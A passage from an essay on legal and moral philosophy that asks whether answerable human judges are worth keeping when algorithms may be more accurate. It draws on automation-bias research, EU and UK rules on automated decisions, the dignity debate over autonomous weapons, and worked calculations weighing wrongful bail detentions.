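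What the human does before signing determines whether the losing party then has a decision-maker who can answer for the decision. American judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted. If a judge reads the draft, checks the argument and would have refused to sign a bad one, she has decided for the reasons in the draft, no matter who wrote them. Stern mentions an English appeal judge who had ChatGPT summarise an area of law, satisfied himself that the summary was accurate, and used it in his judgment. He could answer for that paragraph as well as for the rest of the judgment.

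Meliniotis would allow much less. A summary of a construction dispute contains decisions about which delays matter and which notices are central, and an adjudicator who starts from it will find it hard to see the dispute differently. Over time, he thinks, she turns from an author into an editor, and perhaps into a mere publisher. He would let AI correct her arithmetic and at most help her express conclusions she has already reached.

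His rule would also forbid much of what law clerks do, and it is hard to believe that their help has left American litigants without judges. His point about institutions is stronger, because a court that praises its judges for agreeing with the machine will struggle to explain why they need to sign the decisions.

### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

A judge who intends to check the machine's work may fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily instead of looking for evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it often missed the problem, although the instruments showed it and students without an aid usually noticed. When the aid gave a wrong instruction,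 many followed it even though the instruments contradicted it.

Explanations may not fix this. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) review research on people who work with AI predictions. They report that people often follow wrong recommendations, and that an explanation makes them more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. Reviewers can also err by ignoring good advice.

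Sometimes a reviewer spends too little time on a case to form even a biased judgment. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had used a computer system to help reject over 300,000 claims in two months, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is accurate, doctors signed every rejection without considering the patient's case.

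Such a doctor may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system may likewise absorb the blame for a failure he could do little to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand an aircraft that normally flew itself, and many accounts blamed them for the crash. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who applies Elish's term to people who supervise automated decisions and calls them "largely totemic humans".

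Someone in a moral crumple zone is not answerable in Tasioulas's sense. A judge who signs an order without considering the defendant's case has no reasons of her own to give him, like the county official who accepted responsibility for every order the system issued. Her signature may even leave the defendant worse off, because it makes the order look as if someone had thought about it.

### How often do reviewers overrule the system?

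How often people change a machine's output varies greatly. In Spain, police officers use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violent partners. Officers can change its score, but a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they left it unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases.

Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found much more disagreement in a study of a single Wisconsin bail judge, published in 2025. They randomly varied whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in about 25 per cent of cases when the judge saw it, and in about 30 per cent when the judge did not. So this judge did not simply approve the algorithm's recommendations, and seeing them reduced disagreement only a little.

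People without judicial training seem to follow a machine's advice more readily than judges do. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race in up to 90 per cent of cases. Professional recruiters might do better, since nobody's career was at stake in the experiment and the participants did not have to answer to the candidates.

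These rates don't directly show whether anyone exercised judgment. In the equal-output comparison, the judge and the machine agree about every case, so a judge who carefully reviewed the machine's orders would never overrule one. A reviewer who reversed every twentieth order at random would have a plausible rate of disagreement but no reasons for disagreeing. Sargeant and colleagues also warn that reviewers may overrule a system because of their own stereotypes.

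The important question is whether the reviewer would have refused to sign if there had been good reason to. Airports test their screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans, and a court could similarly test its reviewers by slipping a few bad draft orders into the pile, provided that it caught them before they reached anyone. Sargeant and colleagues suggest a gentler safeguard, which is to make reviewers record their reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. Having to write down why she is jailing a man makes a judge at least more likely to think about him.

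### What the law protects

Legislators began restricting automated decisions about people long before modern AI. France's 1978 data protection statute said that when a court decision involved assessing a person's behaviour, the court could not base it on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Officials and companies could use such processing for such decisions, but not as the sole basis. The current version keeps the stricter rule for courts, which seems to rule out even an advisory risk score like the one the judge consulted before sentencing Paul Zilly.

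The idea spread to the rest of the European Union through a 1995 directive. In a 1992 draft, the European Commission supported the idea by warning that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate his own responsibilities. This warning anticipates the research on automation bias.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive's rule in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.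 A bail hearing would usually fall under a separate directive on criminal justice, which contains a similar rule.

European regulators have advised that a company can't avoid the word "solely" in Article 22 by having an employee press a button. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This is a sensible way to treat a human who merely passes on a machine's verdict, but the ruling leaves open how much a lender must rely on the score for it to apply.

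The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. This classification brings duties such as human oversight. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Meliniotis objects that this ignores the danger that worries him most, a judge who still signs decisions but no longer does the judging. The Act does require that the people who oversee a system be able to stay aware of automation bias, but they can be aware of the bias without overcoming it.

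In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits solely automated decisions by default, as Sargeant and colleagues explain. It keeps a general restriction only for those that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. People must be told about a significant automated decision and be able to respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase that ministers can define. Firms therefore have an incentive to add a human reviewer, because people whose cases have been meaningfully reviewed lose the right to demand human intervention. If the review is perfunctory but passes as meaningful, they get neither a real decision-maker nor the safeguards.

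English courts already run one procedure of this kind. When someone admits a small debt online but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and either side can ask a judge to reconsider them. Few people would consider this procedure an affront to dignity.

### The position in late 2026

The EU may loosen Article 22 as well. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. These conditions are much the same as today's exceptions, but the proposal makes clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision, so a bank would not have to use a loan officer simply because one was available.

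The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the proposal on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists changes on pseudonymised data, abusive requests and data breaches, but does not mention Article 22. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only when its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains unchanged until the Council and Parliament reach a deal. The package's AI provisions are already law. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they postpone the duties for high-risk systems, and those for courts now begin in December 2027.

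### Does a fair trial require a human judge?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. It does not explicitly require the tribunal to be human, and no judgment of the European Court of Human Rights has settled the question. Farooqui's *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("the right to be judged by a human") surveys the scholars who think the requirement is implicit.

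Marcin Górski argued in 2023 that an AI court could not be independent, because it remains a tool of the people who design and control it. He concluded that replacing judges with AI does not seem compatible with a fair trial. This is a good objection to letting a justice ministry run the system. But governments also appoint and pay human judges, and we protect their independence with rules about tenure and interference. Górski would have to show that no such rules could protect a machine. He could answer that a judge's conscience helps them resist pressure, but then independence depends on the same capacity for commitment that Tasioulas describes.

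Zou and Lefley (2025) argue from dignity instead. They read Article 6 as including a right to a human judge because it protects the intrinsic value of human judgment and empathy, and of being heard by a human. This is close to the claim that answerability is valuable in itself, and anyone who doubts that value will not accept their reading of the Convention.

The 1950 drafters' assumption that judges would be human doesn't support the argument, because they also assumed that files would be on paper. Two recent statements give it more support, though neither binds a court. In 2021, the body that represents Europe's bar associations called for a right to a human judge at every stage of proceedings. In July 2025, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's expert on judicial independence, wrote that the right to an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge".

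### Dignity or error correction?

One way to identify a rule's purpose is to imagine that the machine never makes a mistake. A rule meant to correct errors would be pointless, but one that protects dignity would matter as much as before.

| Rule | What it secures | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| French statute of 1978, on courts | No judgment of a person's behaviour based on an automated profile | Dignity, since it applies however accurate the profile is |
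| GDPR, Article 22 | A general right to avoid solely automated decisions, with exceptions | Both: the general right fits dignity, while the right to contest a decision mostly serves to correct errors |
| SCHUFA ruling | The same protection when a human leans heavily on a score | Whatever Article 22 rests on, since it closes a loophole |
| EU AI Act, on courts | Oversight of systems that assist judges | Error correction, except for the statement that the final decision must be human |
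| UK Act of 2025 | Information, a response and human review after an automated decision | Mostly error correction |
| Article 6, as Górski reads it | An independent tribunal | Protection from outside control |
| Article 6, as Zou and Lefley read it | A hearing before a human | Dignity |

The classification is rough, because legislators rarely have a single purpose. The French statute opens with the declaration that computing must not harm human identity, which suggests a concern for dignity, but the legislators may also have doubted that any profile could be accurate. The right to give one's point of view can also matter to people who know that using it won't change the decision.

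The difference will matter more as the systems improve. If a bank can show that human reviewers reverse only one automated refusal in a thousand, and are usually wrong when they do, it has a strong case for abolishing a right of review that exists only to catch mistakes. The same evidence would not be a reason to abolish the French rule for courts, because that rule doesn't depend on the machine being wrong.

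## Which decisions does the value apply to?

If it is good in itself to have a judge who can answer for the decision, we need to explain why people miss such a judge in some cases and not in others. When Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, several players complained that it got calls wrong, but hardly anyone thought it insulting for a machine to judge a serve. Many people who accept the system's calls would object if a machine sentenced the same player for tax fraud.

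Many decisions lie in between. Machines have marked multiple-choice tests since the 1930s without much protest, but a student who has spent a month on an essay may want a person to read it. Tasioulas asks whether letting an automated process rank CVs is disrespectful to job applicants in general, a separate question from whether the ranking is biased. The table lists some decisions, roughly from the least troubling to the most, with four features that might explain why a human should make them.

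| Decision | Does it evaluate conduct? | Is life or liberty at stake? | Does the decider already have duties to the person? | Does the decider exercise public power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a ball in or out | No | No | Yes, an umpire's duty to be fair | No |
| Marking an essay | Yes, the student's work | No | Yes, if her teacher marks it | Sometimes |
| Granting a loan | Partly, since past debts count | No | Usually not | No |
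| Hiring | Partly | No | Usually not | Only if the state is hiring |
| Allocating a ventilator | No | Yes | Yes | Only in a public hospital |
| Sentencing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Killing an enemy soldier | No, only his status matters | Yes | Only duties under the laws of war | Yes |

The order is a matter of intuition. In the robot court experiments, participants' preference for a human judge was not reliably stronger for a manslaughter sentence than for a camera refund.

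### Four candidate criteria

Whether a decision evaluates what a person did is a poor test of whether it needs a human. The test does separate a criminal sentence, which condemns someone's conduct, from a line call, which reports where a ball landed. But it leaves out the patient who needs a ventilator, and also the burglary defendant, since nobody at a bail hearing has yet found that he did anything. It also takes in too much, because chess websites automatically label players' moves as blunders, and players pay for the service.

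Requiring instead that life or liberty be at stake makes the criterion both too broad and too narrow. It covers bail and ventilators, but also implanted defibrillators, which monitor a patient's heart and decide without human input whether to shock it. The patient's life depends on that decision, but she would be foolish to want a cardiologist to deliberate about it first. The criterion also leaves out a university's decision to expel a student for plagiarism and a shop's decision to dismiss a cashier for theft. Neither the student nor the cashier goes to jail, but each has been accused of something and may want a person to hear their response.

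Susienka concentrates on people who already have duties to the person concerned, such as doctors, judges and fellow citizens. She treats weapons separately, partly because battlefield decisions are often too urgent for a human to take back control. Her criterion of an existing duty explains why it seems worse for a judge to hand a case over to an algorithm than for a stranger to ignore it. However, a doctor owes her patient an accurate blood count, and people don't mind that a machine does the counting. Susienka limits her claim to high-stakes decisions, but this doesn't exclude the blood count, since a life may depend on it. The criterion also gives a job applicant no grounds to complain about automated ranking, because she has no relationship with the firm until it hires her.

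The remaining criterion, public power, fits some cases poorly. A person coerced by the state can reasonably demand that whoever uses its power answer to him. But the criterion also covers traffic lights and the computers that tax offices use to calculate what millions of people owe. It excludes a private insurer that refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, although the patient has at least as good a claim to an answerable human as a driver at a red light.

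Sentencing has all four features, which may be why it is such a popular example. The features may be rough signs that the decider has to weigh reasons for and against, and that the person affected could reasonably dispute the weight given to each. Calling a ball in or out requires no such weighing, and nobody disputes what a defibrillator is for. A bail judge, however, has to decide how much a daughter's needs count against the risk of another burglary. If the defendant asks why he must go to jail, someone has to defend that choice and can't do so by citing a measurement. This fits Tasioulas's account, in which rational autonomy includes weighing ends as well as means.

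It would also explain why marking an essay is a harder case than marking a multiple-choice test, since an essay marker must decide how far originality makes up for mistakes. But weighing doesn't fully explain which decisions need an answerable human. Software that assigns seats on a plane weighs passengers' wishes against one another, and nobody demands that it answer for the result, though we could say that the value is present there but trivial. A mandatory life sentence is harder to explain, because it leaves the judge nothing to weigh, yet many people would still want a person to pass it. The need for a human there seems to come from the blame that a sentence expresses. There are probably at least two reasons for wanting an answerable human, and a decision may involve only one of them.

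### Autonomous weapons

The most developed debate about which decisions need a human concerns autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, separates two questions about them in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). The first is whether machines can choose targets properly. To test this, Heyns imagines experts who look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether a human or a machine chose the targets. A machine passes if its results are consistently at least as good as a human's.

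He also asks whether machines should have the power of life and death even if they pass his test. He accepts that they might save many lives, since soldiers often break the laws of war and sometimes commit atrocities out of fear or revenge. He would still forbid any weapon that leaves humans without meaningful control over the use of force. Volokh proposes a similar test, a contest between human and machine judges, but would appoint a machine that won.

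Amanda Sharkey summarises Heyns's reasons in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). Heyns thinks a killing is arbitrary without human deliberation. He also thinks an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object to be destroyed and leaves the target no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity. In his view, the people on whose behalf the weapon kills also lose the opportunity to make a moral decision.

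The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the laws of war need interpretation, unlike the explicit rules of chess. Under the Red Cross's guidance, as Sharkey explains it, soldiers may treat a civilian as a target only if her actions are harmful enough, cause the harm directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. It takes judgment to apply these criteria to a boy who carries messages for a militia. Asaro concludes that the law should forbid killing without an informed and considered human judgment.

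The difficulty of interpreting the rules shows only that machines may interpret them badly. To exclude a machine that interpreted them well, Asaro needs his further claim that justice requires someone with a duty to consider the evidence, think about other interpretations and reach an opinion. That claim applies to courts as much as to armies, and it is close to what Tasioulas says about judges.

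### Two doubters

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that being killed by a machine in itself violates dignity. He thinks dignity belongs to individuals, not to humanity as a whole, and consists of a few basic rights. Sharkey lists them: not to be severely humiliated, to have a minimum of freedom and quality of life, to get help in dire need, and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. Autonomous weapons can violate these rights by keeping civilians in constant dread, but so can missiles and drones controlled by humans.

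Birnbacher considers only civilians, because soldiers are "part of the game". Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, objects that soldiers have rights in war too. For example, their enemies may not kill them by treachery or after they surrender. So a weapon could wrong a soldier even when the other side may lawfully kill him, and the question is whether letting a machine choose him as a target wrongs him.

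Sharkey wants to ban autonomous weapons and agrees that they violate dignity, but she advises campaigners not to rely on this argument, because other weapons also violate dignity and people disagree about what it means. She puts more weight on the machines' inability to reliably tell civilians from fighters. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, recommend the opposite strategy. They warn that if the only objection to a machine is that it confuses farmers with soldiers, the machine becomes acceptable once engineers solve that problem. Opponents of automated courts face the same choice. They can more easily prove that risk scores are biased than that judges must be able to answer for their decisions, but a better program can remove the bias.

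### Landmines and bombs

A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and nobody judges that person first. Bombs and shells often kill almost as indiscriminately. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes a gunner who fires a mortar at enemy positions. The shell may kill any of the soldiers there or none, and nobody chooses which. Leveringhaus infers that a soldier has no special complaint if an autonomous weapon selects him rather than the man beside him.

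Someone may reply that the gunner at least understands what a life is worth. Leveringhaus answers with the example of NATO pilots in the Kosovo war, who flew at 15,000 feet, bombed coordinates they had been given, and never saw the people below. He doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does.

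But an opponent could take a middle position, objecting to both mines and autonomous weapons while accepting the mortar. The gunner and the pilot each decide to fire at a certain place and time, and either could refuse. A mine may kill someone years after anybody last made a decision about it, and an autonomous weapon may also kill at a time and place that nobody chose. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though chiefly because the mines go on killing civilians after a war ends.

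Leveringhaus thinks the possibility of refusal matters. Soldiers have often held their fire despite their orders, out of pity for an enemy who had no right to be spared. Zając considers this possibility of mercy the only argument from dignity that doesn't turn into an argument about something else, but a weak one. He gives an example from the American Civil War. During the Confederate evacuation of Richmond, General Grant saw a mass of retreating enemy soldiers making for a bridge and did not have the heart to turn his artillery on them. He expected to capture them soon anyway. His own soldiers then had to fight them for another week, and he worried throughout that they would escape and become guerrillas. Zając adds that ordinary soldiers know less than Grant did about the risks and have no authority to impose them on their comrades.

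That objection is weaker in court. A judge who shows mercy may also put other people at risk, but the law often gives her the authority to be merciful, and she has time to assess the risk.

### From the battlefield to the courtroom

One can consistently reject the dignity argument about war and accept it about courts. Nobody tells a man the case against him or listens to his reply before a soldier shoots him, and the soldier may have to answer to her commanders but never to him. An autonomous weapon therefore deprives him of very little that a human enemy would have given him. A bail algorithm, however, deprives a defendant of a judge who could hear him and explain her decision.

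Heyns regards autonomous weapons as a test case. If machines may kill, he says, one can ask why they should not make almost any other decision, including those of courts. Although killing is graver than jailing, a country that let a machine fire on enemy soldiers would not have to let one try its citizens, because it promised a hearing to its citizens and not to the soldiers.

Zając's main reply to the dignity argument also works better in war than in court. He says that enemies have a right to be treated in a certain way, not to be thought of in a certain way. This is plausible if the enemy is shot either way. In court, though, listening to a defendant and giving him the reasons one acted on are ways of treating him, so his complaint is not just about what someone was thinking.

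Police work is more like a court hearing than combat is. A police officer normally has to give a suspect the chance to surrender, which an enemy soldier usually doesn't get, so what the suspect says or does in the next few seconds ought to affect whether the officer shoots. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns as calling the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

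In war, the decisions most like a judge's are those about bystanders. Sharkey recounts a distinction between an easy and a hard problem of proportionality. The easy problem is choosing the munition that will kill the fewest children in a nearby school. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies attacking near the school at all. A machine might solve the easy problem by calculation, but the hard one requires someone to weigh the children's lives against the advantage. If such weighing calls for an answerable person, a commander should make that decision, even if a machine then selects the munition.

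### Is "dignity" an empty word?

In 2003, the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept. She argued that in medical ethics it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy, so we could eliminate it "without any loss of content" (quoted in Sharkey). If she is right, someone who says that a machine judge violates the defendant's dignity may only be expressing disapproval in more solemn terms.

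The weapons debate gives her some support. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that autonomous weapons might be preferable on grounds of dignity if they killed instantly, because soldiers with lesser wounds have often died slowly and wretchedly. A concept that can easily support either side doesn't settle much. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, observes that the concept is open enough for even fierce adversaries to agree on it, which helps in drafting a treaty but makes for bad arguments. Zając quotes his complaint that calling an act a violation of dignity seems to justify the judgment that it is wrong, but "only reaffirms it". Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, says that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, and asks for independent evidence.

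Susienka prefers a broad concept of dignity at this stage because it can draw attention to considerations people might otherwise miss. That is a reason to start a discussion with the word "dignity", but Macklin could accept this reason and still ask what the considerations are.

To answer her, a defender must describe what the machine does to the person without using the word "dignity", then explain why that is bad. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* sets a more demanding standard. It says opponents of autonomous weapons have struggled to agree on a property that all such weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. The second condition is too strict, because the same fault can make many different things wrong. Humiliating a prisoner is wrong even though teachers sometimes humiliate pupils. A defender can also object to a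 landmine, or to a judge who signs whatever the computer prints, if they have the same fault as the autonomous weapon.

Tasioulas can meet the more reasonable demand. He can say that nobody made the decision by weighing the reasons, and that nobody can answer to the defendant for it. These claims are true of some procedures and false of others, so they do more than express disapproval. Since Macklin thinks "dignity" just means respect for persons or their autonomy, she has no reason to reject an argument about what such respect requires. Her objection would require Tasioulas to give up the word "dignity", and he would still have to show that the defendant has lost something worth having.

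Giving up the word "dignity" would also make it harder to treat the objection as absolute. Leveringhaus notes that moral theories which put duties before results don't allow anyone to trade dignity for better results, whereas his own argument about human agency might be outweighed if autonomous weapons saved enough lives. Similarly, someone who objects only that the defendant lacks an answerable judge can't assume that this lack outweighs every possible gain in accuracy.

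## How much accuracy is the value worth?

Someone may agree that an answerable judge is good in itself and still prefer a machine that makes far fewer mistakes. Tasioulas leaves open how many extra mistakes we should accept to have such a judge, and sees no reason to think that either judges or machines will be the better choice everywhere. Susienka claims that there is a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and leaves it to public debate to settle which. A city that has to choose needs a more definite answer, and we can at least work out how valuable an answerable judge would have to be to justify a given number of extra mistakes.

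### Three hundred wrongful detentions

Suppose, with invented figures, that human judges wrongly jail 12 per cent of 10,000 defendants who should be released before trial, and that a machine would wrongly jail 9 per cent. Keeping the judges then means 1,200 wrongful detentions instead of 900, or 300 more. In return, all 10,000 defendants have a judge who can answer to them.

Let *v* be the value to one defendant of having such a judge, and *h* the harm of one wrongful detention. If we simply add up gains and losses, the judges are worth keeping only if

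10,000 × *v* > 300 × *h*

which means that *v* must be more than 3 per cent of *h*. If a wrongful detention lasts 90 days, and we measure harm in days, the threshold is 2.7 days. An answerable judge must be worth more to each defendant than avoiding 2.7 days in jail.

Few people would volunteer for three days in jail to get a human judge who would decide exactly as the machine would. That is some reason to doubt that the value is so large, but not a conclusive one, because what people would give up for something can be a poor guide to its importance. Many citizens would sell their vote in the next election for a modest sum, but we still don't think a government may buy it.

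Measuring harm in days can also mislead, because much of the harm may come early. A detained man may lose his job in the first week, and his daughter needs someone to pick her up from school on the first afternoon. If half the harm of a 90-day detention comes at a steady rate over the first three days, he has suffered 3 per cent of the total after just over four hours. Someone who would wait four hours for a human judge, but not three days, might then value having one enough to accept less accuracy.

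The result depends even more on who benefits. Defendants who are released may not care who made the decision. If an answerable judge matters only to those who are jailed, 1,200 of these defendants benefit rather than 10,000, and the threshold rises to 25 per cent of the harm, or 22.5 days. If every defendant benefits from a judge who listens, but only one judge in five listens, 2,000 benefit and the threshold is 13.5 days. If only jailed defendants benefit and only one judge in five listens, 240 benefit, and a proper hearing would have to be worth more to each of them than avoiding the entire 90 days.

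The figure of 300 is also a net figure, since the judges and the machine may make mistakes about different people. If both would wrongly jail the same 600 defendants, replacing the judges with the machine would free 600 others but wrongly jail 300 whom the judges would have released.

### Victims and delays

Courts also release people they should have detained. Suppose there are also 2,000 defendants who will commit a serious crime if released, and that the judges wrongly release 15 per cent of them and the machine 10 per cent. Keeping the judges then leads to 100 more crimes. If each crime does as much harm as a wrongful detention, the total harm from keeping the judges rises by a third. But 12,000 defendants now have an answerable judge, so the threshold rises only from 3 to 3.3 per cent, or three days.

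The more important difference is who bears the risk. A defendant may accept a higher risk of wrongful detention in return for having a human judge, but he cannot accept a risk of burglary on his neighbour's behalf, and she gains nothing from his hearing. Susienka acknowledges in a footnote that judges owe justice and respect to victims too. A judge could also answer to the neighbour by explaining why the defendant was free, which would have some value, but surely less to her than not being burgled.

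The stakes for victims may be much higher than in this example. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* cites an estimate by Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes that, in domestic violence cases, the share of released defendants who offended again could fall from 20 to 10 per cent if courts followed a machine's forecasts. Critics dispute whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. But if the estimate is right, keeping human judges means one more repeat offender for every ten people released, and many of the victims will be women who live with the defendant. It is hard to believe that the defendant's interest in an answerable judge could justify that.

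Delay, by contrast, harms every defendant. If the machine decides on the day of the arrest and a judge takes two days longer, the 10,000 defendants in the original example spend an extra 20,000 days in jail. Adding these to the 27,000 days from the 300 additional wrongful detentions raises the threshold from 2.7 to 4.7 days per defendant. The legal scholar Cox (2026) points out in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that a quick decision can itself serve a person's dignity and autonomy, even if it is less accurate or involves less human contact.

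A city can shorten the wait by hiring more judges, so delay counts against human judges only where nobody will pay for enough of them. That is common; Tasioulas reports a backlog of 100 million cases in Brazil.

### When judges are often wrong

These calculations assume that a judge's answerability is equally valuable whatever her error rate. But on Tasioulas's account, reciprocity loses value when officials systematically depart from the law. If the same is true of answerability, a judge's mistakes both harm people and make her answerability less valuable.

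For example, suppose that an answerable judge who never erred would be worth four days in jail, and that her value falls steadily to nothing as her error rate approaches 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss. At a 12 per cent error rate she is worth about 3.0 days, just above the threshold of 2.7. At 13 per cent she is worth slightly less, while the threshold has risen to 3.6 days, so the city should prefer the machine. If her value had stayed at four days, she would still have been worth keeping at 13 per cent.

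However, it matters whether a judge's mistakes are systematic. If they are scattered and honest, she is still trying to apply the law, and most defendants can rely on her to do so. If she makes the same number of mistakes, but all about people from one neighbourhood, she has stopped applying the law to them. Her answerability may then be worth little to those defendants, though still as much as ever to everyone else.

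A more extreme case comes from *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, in which two judges in the same Miami court granted asylum to 5 and 88 per cent of Colombian applicants. Suppose the judges had similar cases, each with one right answer, and each judge heard 100 applicants, of whom 50 deserved asylum. One judge wrongly refused at least 45 and the other wrongly admitted at least 38, which makes at least 83 mistakes in 200 cases. This minimum is the same for any number of deserving applicants between 5 and 88. On these assumptions, the two judges were wrong on average at least 41.5 per cent of the time, and applicants probably gained little from the judges being answerable.

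The assumption that each case has one right answer may be too strong. Tasioulas distinguishes between decisions that depart from the law and differing decisions that the law equally permits, such as different sentences for the same crime. People disagree about whether giving similar offenders different sentences within the permitted range is a moral defect. But it is hard to believe that asylum law is so open that grant rates of 5 and 88 per cent are both acceptable.

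We can't infer from the disparity how accurate a machine would be. A program that refused every applicant would be consistent but often wrong. Better training, or an appeal court that noticed such differences, might also correct the judges without replacing them.

### How large are the real gains?

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the New York bail study that Fry describes. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random and some judges were much more lenient than others. This let them start with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they knew, and use the algorithm to pick which of them a stricter court should have jailed. They then compared its choices with the results of the stricter judges.

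If a city jails a quarter of its defendants, the estimated possible cut of 41.8 per cent in jailing would keep 1,045 of every 10,000 defendants out of jail. If each of them would otherwise have spent 90 days there, an answerable judge would have to be worth about 9.4 days of freedom to every defendant to justify forgoing the cut. But the data end in 2013, and New York has since changed its bail law considerably, so the estimate applies to the earlier system.

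More recent evidence is mixed. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and the rest performed better. How much accuracy a city loses by keeping human judges therefore depends on which judges it keeps.

Tasioulas cites three Stanford scholars who say that, without strong evidence such as a randomised trial, hopes for AI judges are "nothing more than wishful thinking". Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues ran such a trial with a single Wisconsin bail judge, though it tested only an algorithm's advice. The judge outperformed both the algorithm and a language model that the researchers tried in the judge's place, so the study gave little support to those hopes. If a judge is more accurate than the machine, keeping her sacrifices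 no accuracy, and even someone who cares only about results should keep her.

Language models have done better on written legal questions. Cox mentions the American lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who in 2024 gave the briefs from Supreme Court cases to Claude, Anthropic's model, and declared it "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now". Claude reached the same result as the court in 27 of 37 cases. Always guessing that the court would overturn the decision under review would have scored about as well, because it does so in roughly 70 per cent of the cases it hears. Unikowsky was also impressed by Claude's arguments, but he was the only evaluator, and Volokh's test calls for a panel.

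Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have compared models with judges more systematically. In 2025 they gave GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to about thirty American federal judges. The versions differed in what precedent required and in how sympathetic the defendant was. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas the judges did roughly the reverse. Their 2026 study used a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and federal judges gave it 52 per cent of the time.

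If bail judges trailed a machine by 48 percentage points, having an answerable judge would have to be worth 43 days in jail. But the figure shouldn't be applied to bail hearings, because the researchers supplied the facts and chose a question with an answer they could mark as correct. A bail judge has to find out the facts and decide how much a daughter's needs matter. It also isn't obvious that ignoring sympathy is always more accurate. If the law permits mercy, a judge who responds to a sympathetic defendant may be applying the law well.

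### What accuracy is a defendant owed?

So far we have treated accuracy as one good to weigh against others. A defendant may object that he has a right to accuracy, and that a court that ought to release him should not use a procedure it knows to be less accurate.

"Principle, Policy, Procedure", an essay in Dworkin's *A Matter of Principle* (1985), discusses this kind of objection. People have a right not to be convicted of crimes they did not commit. Suppose juries of 25 would be slightly more accurate than juries of 12, but much slower and more expensive. A country that keeps juries of 12 will convict some innocent people whom larger juries would have acquitted. If everyone had a right to the most accurate trial possible, whatever the expense, every criminal justice system would violate it.

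At the other extreme, a country could choose its procedures just by adding up their costs and benefits for everyone. Dworkin thinks this would leave the innocent with an empty right not to be convicted, because the state could deny them the procedures they need to enforce it. He also rejects the usual formula that courts should strike "the right balance" between the individual and the community, because it only restates the problem. And since the community's interests already include the individual's, it isn't clear what is left to balance. His middle position is that people are entitled to procedures that give proper and consistent weight to the special wrong of convicting the innocent.

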